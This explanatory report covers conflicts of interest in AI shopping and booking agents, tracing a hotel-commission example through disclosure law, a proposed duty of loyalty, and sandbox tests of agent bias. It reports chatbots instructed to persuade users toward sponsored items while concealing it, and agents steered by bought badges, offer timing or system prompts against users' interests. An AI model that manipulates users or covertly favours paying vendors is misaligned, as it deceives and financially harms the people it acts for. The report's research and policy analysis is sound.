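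Reports from vendors would provide a second source. US law already requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a searchable database. If hotels had to report the commissions they pay and providers the commissions they receive, a regulator could compare the two lists, and a provider could hide the payment from Hotel C only if Hotel C also left it out.

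### Disclosure that software can read

Traditional disclosure rules keep notices short because people have limited attention, but software can read a long disclosure for each of five hotels in a moment. In the CERRE paper, Busch therefore proposes moving from "compliance by design" to "compliance by protocol". Companies would build duties to inform consumers, obtain consent and offer redress into the technical protocols agents use to buy things. CERRE expects this to make compliance largely self-enforcing.

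For example, a payment protocol could require a statement of commercial ties with every order and reject orders without one, as a web form does when a customer leaves a required box empty. The statement for Hotel C might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-07 10:02",
  "vendor": "Hotel C",
  "price_usd": 180.00,
  "tie": "commission",
  "paid_by": "Hotel C",
  "paid_to": "agent provider",
  "rate_percent": 15,
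  "amount_usd": 27.00,
  "used_in_ranking": "yes",
  "other_ties": {
    "advertising": "none",
    "shareholding": "none",
    "data_licence": "unknown"
  },
  "cheapest_equivalent": {
    "vendor": "Hotel B",
    "price_usd": 150.00,
    "amount_usd": 0.00
  },
  "signed_by": "agent provider"
}
```

An employer could set its travel software to block any booking that pays a commission when an equivalent room costs less. Hotel C pays a $27 commission and costs $30 more than Hotel B, so the software would block the booking and refer the decision to an employee. A deployer that has not asked its developer about data licences should have to write "unknown" rather than "none".

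The protocol can check that the provider has filled in a field, but not that the answer is true. A provider could enter "no" under "used_in_ranking" even if its system prompt favours partners. But the provider would have signed that statement, so a regulator could hold the provider responsible if a test or an internal document later contradicted it. Hotel C could also sign the commission rate, since it knows what it pays, but it could not confirm the answer about ranking because it does not know how the agent ranks hotels.

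The software that reads the statement also has to be independent of the provider. If only the provider's agent receives it, the company with the conflict of interest decides how to handle that conflict. An employer's travel system, a bank or a second agent chosen by the user would be a better recipient.

According to Legal 500, Article 27 of the Digital Fairness Act eases information duties when software acts on both sides of a transaction. This would support Busch's approach if the final text lets companies send the information in a form that software can read, but if it lets them leave the information out, the traveller's software would have nothing to check.

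### Payments that pass through several companies

In the basic example, Hotel C pays the provider directly, so both companies know about the $27. Online travel often has more intermediaries. Suppose Hotel C pays a booking platform 20%, or $36. The platform passes $18 to an affiliate network, which keeps $3 and pays the agent's provider $15. Hotel C may not know that an agent made the booking, and the provider may not know what Hotel C paid. The provider could honestly report $15 from an affiliate network without naming Hotel C.

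Online advertising shows how hard such payments can be to trace. DG CNECT's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), published by the EU, found that transparency had improved only piecemeal since the Digital Markets Act. Even advertisers and publishers, whose own money is involved, lack the information they need to decide where to spend it. But tracing can improve. When the accounting firm PwC followed British advertisers' money in 2020, it could not account for 15% of their spending, compared with 3% in a second study published in 2023.

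One remedy is for each company to add its own payment to the booking record before passing it on, so that the provider receives a statement showing both the $36 and the $15. Another is to make a company responsible for disclosure by the next one in the chain. The Digital Fairness Act would do this for influencers by requiring brands to ensure, by contract or other means, that the influencers they use disclose their advertising. A similar rule could require Hotel C and the platform to deal only with agents that disclose commissions.

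### Ties that change by the hour or outlast a contract

A hotel with empty rooms might raise the commission it pays from 15% to 20% at six in the evening, and an advertiser's payment can depend on an auction held during the search. A page of general terms would soon be out of date. But the provider's software needs the current rate to bill the hotel, so it can usually add that rate to each booking record.

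Bonuses are harder to report because the provider may not know the amount yet. Suppose Hotel C's chain pays 15%, but raises the rate to 18% on all of a month's bookings once the agent has made 1,000 of them. The commission on the $180 room could be $27 or $32.40. If every room costs $180, the thousandth booking is worth an extra $5,400 to the provider, because it raises the commission on the other 999 as well. A notice that gave only the standard rate would leave out the provider's strongest reason to choose this chain near the end of the month. The provider should at least disclose the bonus and how close the agent is to 1,000 bookings.

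A model can keep a preference from training after the commercial tie behind it ends. If a developer rewarded a model for bookings at partner hotels in 2025 and the partnership ended in 2026, the model might still favour those hotels. An accurate list of current ties would not reveal this. Developers could record the commercial contracts in force while they trained each model and give that record to every deployer of the model. A preference learned from ordinary web text would involve no tie to report, so only tests of the agent's behaviour could reveal it.

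### Confidential contracts

Hotels and platforms often agree to keep their commission rates secret. A legal duty to disclose would normally override such an agreement, but companies may have good reasons for secrecy. For example, Hotel C might have negotiated a lower rate than its competitors, and the provider would not want the other hotels to demand the same.

Publishing negotiated prices can also reduce competition. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual buyers paid for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. Economists who studied the case attributed the rise to weaker competition, because suppliers could now see each other's prices. Public commission rates might similarly help providers keep their commissions high, and hotels might pass the cost on to guests.

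Giving exact rates only to regulators would reduce this risk. The traveller's notice could then show a range, such as "$20 to $30", since anyone who knows the $27 and the $180 price can calculate the 15% rate. The traveller would still learn that the provider has a substantial interest in Hotel C, but competitors could narrow the range by making many searches.

### Free-speech limits in the United States

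A US law that requires companies to disclose commercial ties must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of their services. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. A requirement to disclose that "Hotel C pays us $27 for this booking" would probably meet this test.

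Providers might cite *Riley* (1988), in which the Court struck down a North Carolina law requiring professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money they collected had gone to charity. That requirement resembles a commission notice, but the Court treated charitable appeals as fully protected speech, whereas a hotel booking is an ordinary commercial transaction.

The risk grows when the required statement is long or expresses a judgement. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a notice that California required from unlicensed pregnancy centres, partly because it could drown out the centres' own message. A law that required a full list of advertising contracts before every booking might fail for a similar reason. A law that made providers state that their agent "may not act in your interest" might also fail, because providers could dispute that description.

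Courts can also block laws that require reports to a regulator. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle content such as hate speech, because it considered that the reports would force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A report of commission rates and shareholdings contains only business facts, so requiring it would be easier to defend than requiring a report on why the agent ranks one hotel above another.

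## Does disclosure protect users, or is a stronger duty needed?

Even an accurate notice about the $27 commission helps the traveller only if it leads to a better booking. Experiments with chatbots and human advisers suggest that simple notices often achieve little and sometimes backfire. Some scholars and a US senator therefore want a duty that limits how providers act on a conflict of interest, as well as making them disclose it.

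### Labels on a persuasive chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most direct test. In two experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers preregistered both experiments, publishing their predictions and methods in advance. Their software randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

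Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The accuracy score in the table is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. People who noticed nothing score zero.

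| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

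Random choice would have produced about 20%, so a high position on the page had little effect by itself. Persuasion made the difference, and the five models were about equally good at it.

The warning and labels reduced the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the published margins of error, the true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. The researchers also recruited the two groups about three weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. But even a 12-point reduction would have left the labelled chatbot far more influential than the neutral one.

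The chatbot's methods may explain why the labels did so little. It praised sponsored books, but it also added caveats to the others or described them briefly and blandly. Conversations in which it did more of this were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, though this is a correlation, because the models chose their own techniques. Still, the traveller would not learn from a label beside Hotel C that the agent had called Hotel B's location "less convenient" because of the commission. Some models also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

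Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive, unlabelled chatbot reported any bias, although those who did usually named the right books. With labels, the accuracy score was 35.1%, which probably understates how many people saw the labels, since some may not regard openly advertised promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the labels but did not consider them when judging the chatbot's advice.

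The experiment provides less evidence about harm. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, a difference that was not significant. When the researchers then revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. The fall was the same for people who had seen the labels, so they had apparently learned less from the labels than from the later explanation.

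Participants received the books for free, so nobody faced a loss like the $30 overpayment at Hotel C. People who spend their own money might read a label more carefully. The labels also gave no information about alternatives, so the experiment did not test a notice that names a cheaper equivalent.

Other evidence also suggests that labels are easy to miss. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) reports Tang and colleagues' finding that a substantial share of readers did not recognise that a recommendation was sponsored, even when the text disclosed it.

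### When human advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins seen briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars up close sent the students written suggestions. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more for higher estimates suggested about $20 when the students did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did.

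The estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the added exaggeration, and they earned less than those who did not know about it. The advisers may have exaggerated more to counter the discount they expected, or because they felt that a warning entitled them to.

Salvi and colleagues found no such reaction in chatbots, which used nearly the same techniques with and without labels. A provider whose sales fell after it introduced labels could still rewrite the system prompt to make the agent more persuasive.

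A 2004 experiment by two FTC economists, Lacko and Pappalardo, found that disclosure can also make it harder for people to identify the cheaper loan. More than 500 recent mortgage customers compared a loan from a broker with one from a direct lender. Some saw a disclosure of what the broker earned from the loan, which a proposed federal rule would have required from brokers but not lenders. When the broker's loan was cheaper, about 90% of people who saw no disclosure identified it correctly, compared with roughly two-thirds of those who saw one.

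A commission notice could cause the same mistake. Suppose Hotel C cost $140 instead of $180 but still paid a commission. A traveller who saw a notice beside Hotel C alone might pay $150 for Hotel B instead. Displaying the prices might not prevent this, because people in the FTC experiment made the mistake even though they could see what each loan cost. A fair rule would at least cover every way a provider can profit from a booking, so that a hotel the provider owns doesn't look more trustworthy than one that pays it a commission.

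Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and most turned it down if they would have to disclose it. A provider might decide to charge every hotel the same fee rather than display an awkward notice. The disclosure requirement would then help even travellers who never read such notices.

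### When software reads the label

An agent could act on a label that a person would overlook. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" tag made shopping agents less likely to pick a product, while an "Overall Pick" tag made them much more likely to. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) suggests that agents may discount ordinary advertising labels but give extra weight to signals that look independent or authoritative.

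This could protect users from some advertising, but it could also make agents reject a sponsored hotel that is the best choice. It also gives platforms a reason to sell badges such as "Top choice" instead of labelled advertisements. A disclosure rule for software would therefore have to cover any mark that a vendor can buy.

The agent also has to be able to find the label. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, sent agents to a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website. In the subscription tasks, the agents never clicked on side banners that were only linked images, but they did use a banner when the researchers added a proper button to the page's code. The agents also never scrolled more than two screens down. The study tested advertisements rather than disclosure notices, and its models are now old, but an agent could miss a notice inside an image or at the bottom of a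 page for the same reasons.

An agent that reads a notice also may not weigh it as the user would. When the agents had to enter a prize draw that required a purchase, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought a subscription in every trial.

Labels also give little protection if the provider that earns the commission instructs its agent to ignore them or limits which booking sites the agent searches.

### Could better disclosure be enough?

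Defenders of disclosure can fairly say that a "Sponsored" label is a weak form of it. A notice that names the cheaper hotel might work better, especially if users have time to reconsider. Research on human advisers gives some support for allowing that time. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people often felt pressure to follow advice even after a disclosure had made them trust it less. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or change their minds later. A right to cancel for free within 24 hours might therefore make a notice more useful.

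These improvements all take up the user's time, which an agent is supposed to save. A traveller who has to compare hotels before every booking, for example, has delegated very little of the task. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms.

Disclosure to a regulator avoids this problem, because the regulator can employ people and software to read the reports. But disclosure alone doesn't settle what the regulator may do with the reports. Suppose the logs and contracts show that an agent regularly picks more expensive hotels when they pay a commission. If the law requires only disclosure, the provider has complied as long as its notices were accurate. To stop the steering, the regulator would need another rule that makes it unlawful.

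Competition might also limit the harm. Maier and colleagues expect new services to compare prices across AI assistants. They argue that these services would make it hard to inflate prices, because a comparison query costs a fraction of a cent. This is plausible for hotels, where a second agent can repeat the search, as long as that agent's provider doesn't have the same commission deals. Maier and colleagues accept that price comparison would not help someone in financial distress whose assistant recommends a payday loan, because that person cannot shop around.

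### The argument for a duty of loyalty

Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, auditing system prompts and restricting some persuasive techniques. A duty of loyalty would be a general legal standard with the same aim.

The duty of loyalty comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. An agent who buys them for $9,000, bills the client $10,000 and keeps the difference has broken the duty. The paper compares this with an AI agent that finds a product at $425 but buys it for $450 because its company has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did the same would have acted disloyally.

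The argument for imposing such a duty on AI providers has five steps:

1. Users delegate a choice and often cannot see the options that the agent rejected.
2. The provider can make money when the agent chooses against the user's interest.
3. Disclosure does not reliably prevent this.
4. The law already requires loyalty from people with similar power over someone else's affairs, such as lawyers and investment advisers.
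5. Existing law does not clearly require it from AI providers, so legislators should.

The claim that users cannot see the alternatives is strongest for agents that book without asking and weaker for a service like Google's AI Mode, which shows a list of hotels. The case against relying on disclosure rests mostly on tests of simple labels, and it would be weaker if tests showed that a notice naming a cheaper hotel protected users.

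The comparison with lawyers is the most disputed step, because critics see an AI agent as a tool, like a hammer, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, replies that a hammer does not converse like a person or give advice on every part of someone's life. The duty would also fall on the companies that design and deploy the system, since software cannot owe a duty. This reply is convincing for a chatbot that acts as a trusted adviser, but less so for an agent that compares five hotels without talking to the user. In that case, the better argument is that the user has handed over a decision and the money to carry it out.

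Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that courts probably would not impose the duty without new legislation, because the law treats software as an instrument of the person who uses it. A legal agent must also be under the client's control, and users do not control the provider. They propose a statute modelled on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which imposes duties on a company only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A provider would owe the user loyalty while its AI agent books a hotel, but not when the provider sells advertising elsewhere.

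Their version would ban steering only when it "materially" undermines the user's interests. An extra $30 sounds material, since it is 20% of Hotel B's price, but a court might decide that an extra $3 is not. They argue that companies can balance loyalty to users against duties to shareholders, because healthcare and financial firms already do.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner's bill would put a similar idea into law. Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). A June discussion draft of the bill sets out the duties in full (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes similar duties in the introduced version.

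The draft covers agents that users authorise to act for them on a large online platform, meaning one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. It could cover a booking through a big travel platform, but would not cover one made directly on a small hotel's website.

The agent may not act in a way that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". This wording is awkward because Hotel C pays the provider, and the software gains nothing. The FTC, which would enforce the law, could probably rely on two other clauses, which ban conduct that causes reasonably foreseeable harm to the user and conduct that goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Few travellers would expect an agent to pay $30 more for an equivalent room.

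The agent must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records of its actions, which the user can request. These records could leave out Hotel B, so they are not a full decision log. In July, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026) said that agents would have to act in users' "best interests", but the June draft is somewhat narrower. It bans harmful conduct and careless work but does not require the agent to find the best available option.

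Its most important difference from a disclosure rule is that users cannot waive the duties by contract, terms of service or any form of consent. The table compares what would happen under each approach if the traveller learned of the $27 and agreed to Hotel C anyway.

| Rule | Effect of the traveller's agreement |
|---|---|
| Law of agency, for human agents | Usually makes the booking lawful, if the agent acted in good faith and revealed all the important facts |
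| Digital Fairness Act, as proposed | Satisfies the duty to disclose and ask for confirmation |
| Stanford proposal | Does not clearly excuse steering that materially harms the traveller |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Does not waive any duty, though a traveller who really wants Hotel C can still instruct the agent to book it |

### What robo-advisers show

Automated investment services have worked under a duty of loyalty for more than a decade. Robo-advisers such as Betterment and Wealthfront, which emerged in the US between about 2008 and 2012, ask clients about their goals and risk tolerance, assign them to a category and invest their money in a matching portfolio. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, explain that rules on suitable advice and clients' best interests already existed when these services entered the field. The firm owed the duty, so legislators did not have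 to decide whether software could be loyal.

The duty did not remove the conflicts of interest. Gamba and colleagues describe platforms that earn money from their own investment funds and from "cash sweeps", which place clients' spare cash in accounts that pay below-market interest. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against Charles Schwab over this kind of arrangement. Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. Schwab's analysis had shown that holding this cash would leave clients worse off in most market conditions. Schwab subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

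But the case was mainly about what Schwab had told its clients, not about whether it could hold so much cash. The SEC's interpretation of the duty lets advisers either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully enough for clients to give informed consent, so in practice a duty of loyalty can become a disclosure rule. The ban on waivers in Warner's draft would help prevent that.

The SEC proposed stricter rules on conflicts of interest in the algorithms themselves, but withdrew them in 2025 after industry opposition. European experience also gives little reason to rely on explanations alone. Gamba and colleagues cite research on robo-advisers in which explanations sometimes made users trust a recommendation more without helping them understand it.

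### Objections to the duty

Terms such as "reasonable expectations" and "ordinarily prudent person" leave providers unsure what they may do. Warner's draft would let the FTC fill in the details by regulation and recognise independent bodies to certify agents. When the draft came out, Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* noted that prerequisites such as privacy and security protections were not yet in place.

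A narrower rule would be easier to apply. A law could prohibit commissions from affecting which vendor an agent chooses, and a paired test could check whether they do. This rule wouldn't cover agents that serve their users badly for other reasons, but those failures don't involve a conflict of interest.

A duty of loyalty doesn't require an agent to book the cheapest hotel, which critics could object is often not the best. In another example from Riedl and Desai, a client lets an agent spend up to $100 to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. The agent pays UPS $95, although the US Postal Service charges $75, because the post has been unreliable lately. That choice is probably within the agent's authority. By the same logic, an agent could loyally book Hotel C for its better location, but booking it for the commission would be disloyal. Whether the agent meets the duty therefore depends on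 its reason for the choice, which a single booking doesn't reveal.

Enforcement would fall to the FTC, since Warner's draft gives users no right to sue and few would sue over $30 anyway. The draft makes the provider responsible when its agents show "a pattern or practice" of violations, and it counts each affected user as a separate violation when the FTC sets a fine. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation from companies that knowingly break its rules. With 100,000 affected travellers, the maximum fine would exceed $5 billion, compared with $2.7 million in commissions. Courts would almost certainly impose far less, but even a small fraction of the maximum would make steering unprofitable if the FTC had a realistic chance of detecting it.

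The bill largely leaves open how to handle ordinary mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill does not specify whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider should bear the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

The strongest practical objection is that the duties would make free services harder to sustain. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to strain businesses that rely on advertising and user profiles, and to push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. In the hotel example, the traveller would still benefit. If the provider booked Hotel B and openly charged a $27 fee, the traveller would pay $177 in total, $3 less than at Hotel C. But many commissions do not change the booking. If every hotel paid the same percentage, a ban on commissions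 would mostly replace a free service with a paid one.

Britain banned commissions on new retail investment advice at the end of 2012. Sales of products that had paid high commissions then fell, but an official review in 2016 found that advice was often too expensive to be worthwhile for people with small sums to invest. A duty of loyalty for AI agents could reduce this problem by allowing equal fees from all vendors and banning only payments that affect the agent's choice.

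### The precedent of airline reservation systems

US regulators have banned biased rankings before. From 1976, American Airlines and United Airlines installed their reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agencies. Agents used them to compare flights on many airlines, and each owner listed its own flights ahead of more convenient ones on rival airlines. Agents made most of their bookings from the first screen. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system.

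Travel agents knew which airline owned their reservation system, so telling them would have added little. From November 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, went beyond disclosure and prohibited airline-owned systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights. The systems had to apply the same criteria to every airline and reveal the criteria and their weights to anyone who asked. Rivals could check compliance by looking at a screen, which is much easier than finding out how a language model compared five hotels.

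The rules did not remove every incentive to steer. Airlines paid travel agencies bonus commissions for bringing in more business, so a travel agent with a neutral screen could still have a reason to recommend a particular airline. The owners also charged other airlines booking fees, which a 1988 study by the Department of Transportation found to be well above cost.

By 2004 the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and more travellers were booking online. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over the rules, let most of them expire that January and the ban on biased displays expire in July. Without airline owners, the companies running the systems had less reason to favour one airline, but they could still sell airlines a better position. In 2016 the department adopted a weaker rule that prohibited only undisclosed bias in online displays that compare airlines.

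The 1984 ban shows that regulators can prohibit biased rankings outright when the criteria are open to inspection. It also shows the danger of basing a ban on one kind of commercial tie, since the ban lost its main justification when the airlines sold the systems, even though payments for position remained possible. An AI agent both ranks the options, as the screen did, and books one, as the travel agent did. A rule that covered only the order of its search results would still allow the provider to base the agent's choice of hotel on the $27.

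## What can a sandbox show about an agent, and which sandboxes exist?

A tester who can switch Hotel C's commission on and off while keeping everything else the same can measure how much the commission changes an agent's choices. Researchers have built several test environments that allow this, and found that agents often respond strongly to things a user would not care about, such as where a product appears on a page. Most regulatory sandboxes instead give firms advice or relief from rules, and they rarely require anyone to run such a test.

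### ACES, a mock shop

ACES, the test environment used in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, pairs a shopping agent with a mock online shop. The researchers ask the agent to buy, for example, a mousepad for someone with no particular requirements. The page shows eight products in two rows of four.

Before each trial, software shuffles the products' positions and randomly changes each product's price, rating and number of reviews. About two-thirds of the new prices fall between 26% below and 35% above the original. The software also randomly assigns labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". The agent studies the page, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. Each of the three models tested made between about 3,750 and 3,950 choices.

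In a real shop, the products at the top of the page may be there because they are good. Shuffling breaks that link, so if an agent still picks products from the top row more often, the position must be the cause. The researchers then fit a statistical model, which in simplified form is:

Uᵢ = position + labels + β ln(price) + γ(rating) + δ ln(reviews) + product

Pᵢ = exp(Uᵢ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

Uᵢ measures how attractive product i is to the agent, and Pᵢ is the probability that the agent picks it. The sum is over all the products on the page. The "product" term accounts for anything else that makes a product more popular, such as its brand.

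The study tested household goods, but its figures for Claude Sonnet 4 can illustrate a choice between two otherwise identical hotels, B and C, where C costs 20% more. The model's β was −1.62, so raising a product's price by 20% multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.2 to the power of −1.62, or 0.74.

| Situation | Probability of choosing Hotel C |
|---|---|
| No labels, equally good positions | 43% |
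| Hotel C has a "Sponsored" label | 39% |
| Hotel C has an "Overall Pick" label | 68% |
| Hotel C is in the top row and Hotel B in the bottom row | 72% |

The effect of position varied widely between models. Moving an item from the bottom row to the top offset about a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best column also differed between models. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect, nor did giving them a plain text list instead of a picture of the page.

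A new version of a model could change these preferences. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the researchers repeated the trials with the same products. One smartwatch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points, and the model went from slightly avoiding the top row to favouring it. A test result therefore applies to one version of an agent, and a regulator would need to test again after each major update.

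### Do newer agents still care about position?

These models date from 2025. A later version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, which covers GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro, again reports that position effects differ between models.

Other studies suggest that the problem depends heavily on the model and its settings. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the models recommended a hotel only 2 to 4 percentage points less often when it appeared lower in a list of five than when it came first. Position barely affected most of them, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash the advantage of coming first was about 26 points. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that position affected the final choice mainly when models used less reasoning effort. A provider that reduces reasoning effort to save money could therefore make its agent easier to steer.

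Even a moderate preference for the first option can distort a test. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an agent picked the first of two options in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. If a tester always listed Hotel C first, part of its apparent advantage would come from the order. The tester can avoid this problem by listing each hotel first equally often.

The same study measures how much extra an agent will pay for a product that carries a persuasive cue. When GPT-4o chose between two identical pairs of headphones, one priced 10% higher, it picked the more expensive pair only 1% of the time. But a cue that appealed to authority was worth 19.8% of the price. If the same held for hotels, such a cue would be worth about $30 on Hotel B's price of $150, enough to offset the difference between B and C.

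### ABxLab, which rewrites web pages

ACES requires researchers to build a shop. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ABxLab, software that avoids this by intercepting a web page and changing it before the agent reads it. In principle, it works on any website.

The researchers gave agents 50 pairs of similar products from a copy of an online store, with each product open in its own browser tab. They used ABxLab to add a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" to the first product, the second or neither. With ten different sentences, this made 1,500 combinations. The full study covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. In later rounds, the researchers chose products with equal ratings, then used ABxLab to make the prices equal too.

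When ratings and prices were equal, the added sentence raised a product's chance of selection by an average of 62 percentage points for GPT-4o, 56 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53 for GPT-5. The most effective sentence stated that the product was the top pick of the review site Wirecutter.

Thirty people also chose between the original pairs, whose ratings and prices differed. The sentences raised their chance of picking a product by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 31 for GPT-4o and 37 for Claude Sonnet 4 on the same pairs. Higher ratings shifted the choices of 14 of the 17 models by at least 30 points, but shifted people's choices by only 5, an effect that was not statistically significant. The human figures are less certain than the models' because the sample was small.

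When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the added sentences had almost no effect, but when they said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents followed them nearly every time. An agent could therefore pass a test with one type of user and fail with another, so a tester should vary the requests as well as the hotels.

An auditor could use this method to remove a "preferred partner" label from a booking platform's pages and see whether the agent's choices changed. The auditor could not remove an instruction in the provider's system prompt this way, because it never passes through a web page.

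### Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market

Some effects appear only when many agents deal with one another. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a market in which agents represent both customers and invented businesses. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or contractors, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

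The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

U = V × F − P

V is what a suitable order is worth to the customer and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. An agent that pays for an unsuitable meal therefore leaves its customer worse off by the full price.

When the researchers gave agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

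The agents' largest bias was toward the first offer to arrive. When three businesses made equivalent proposals, agents accepted the first one between 60% and 100% of the time. Position in the search results had little effect on the strongest models' choices. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents accept the first acceptable offer instead of comparing several.

A provider could exploit this by passing on Hotel C's offer slightly before Hotel B's. No label or instruction would be visible, and the trick would show up in the decision log only if the log recorded when each offer arrived. The models in this study are about a year old or more, so a tester would need to check whether current models still do this.

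### Separating what an agent sees from what it prefers

A test environment can also show at what stage an agent is steered. In a follow-up to the marketplace experiments described earlier, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agent visited the product's page in 45 of 60 trials and never bought it. After the move, it visited the page in all 60 and bought the product in 48. The better position mainly made the agent more likely to buy a product it would usually have seen anyway.

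They also used the environment to test a remedy, software that makes an agent settle the user's goals before it browses and check its decision before it buys. On a subset of tasks, this raised the share of best purchases by GPT-5.6 Terra from 11.7% to 66.7%. The share for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose to only 4.2%. A provider whose agent fails a test could use the same environment to check whether a change has solved the problem.

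### A paired test of the hotel booking

None of these studies switched a real provider's commission on and off. To do that for the hotel example, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Copy the agent, with the same model version, system prompt, tools and reasoning effort that customers get.
2. Connect it to an invented booking platform that lists the five hotels from the example.
3. Write a varied set of requests for a well-rated room under $200, and decide in advance to count how often the agent books Hotel C.
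4. Run every request with Hotel C's commission and again without it. Shuffle the order of the hotels, and swap their names between runs so that a preference for one name cannot affect the result.
5. Compare the two rates.

The tester should remove the commission from the provider's contract records, not just from the page the agent reads. Those records may determine which hotels the system prompt lists as partners or which ones the search returns first. If the tester deleted only a label on the page, any such influence would remain, and the agent could wrongly pass the test.

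Suppose the agent books Hotel C in 240 of 400 runs with the commission and 160 of 400 without it. The calculation is:

Difference = 240/400 − 160/400 = 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points

Standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4/400 + 0.4 × 0.6/400) ≈ 3.5 points

95% interval = 20 ± 1.96 × 3.5 ≈ 13 to 27 points

The interval is far from zero, so the shift is very unlikely to be due to chance. Across 100,000 bookings, a 20-point shift would mean that 20,000 travellers each paid $30 more because of the commission, or $600,000 in total.

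The test cannot identify those travellers. The agent books Hotel C 60 times in 100 with the commission and 40 times in 100 without it. If the commission never stops the agent from booking Hotel C, it caused one in three of the Hotel C bookings. Any particular traveller who stayed there would therefore have a one-in-three chance of having been steered. That would usually be too low to win a lawsuit but high enough to interest a regulator.

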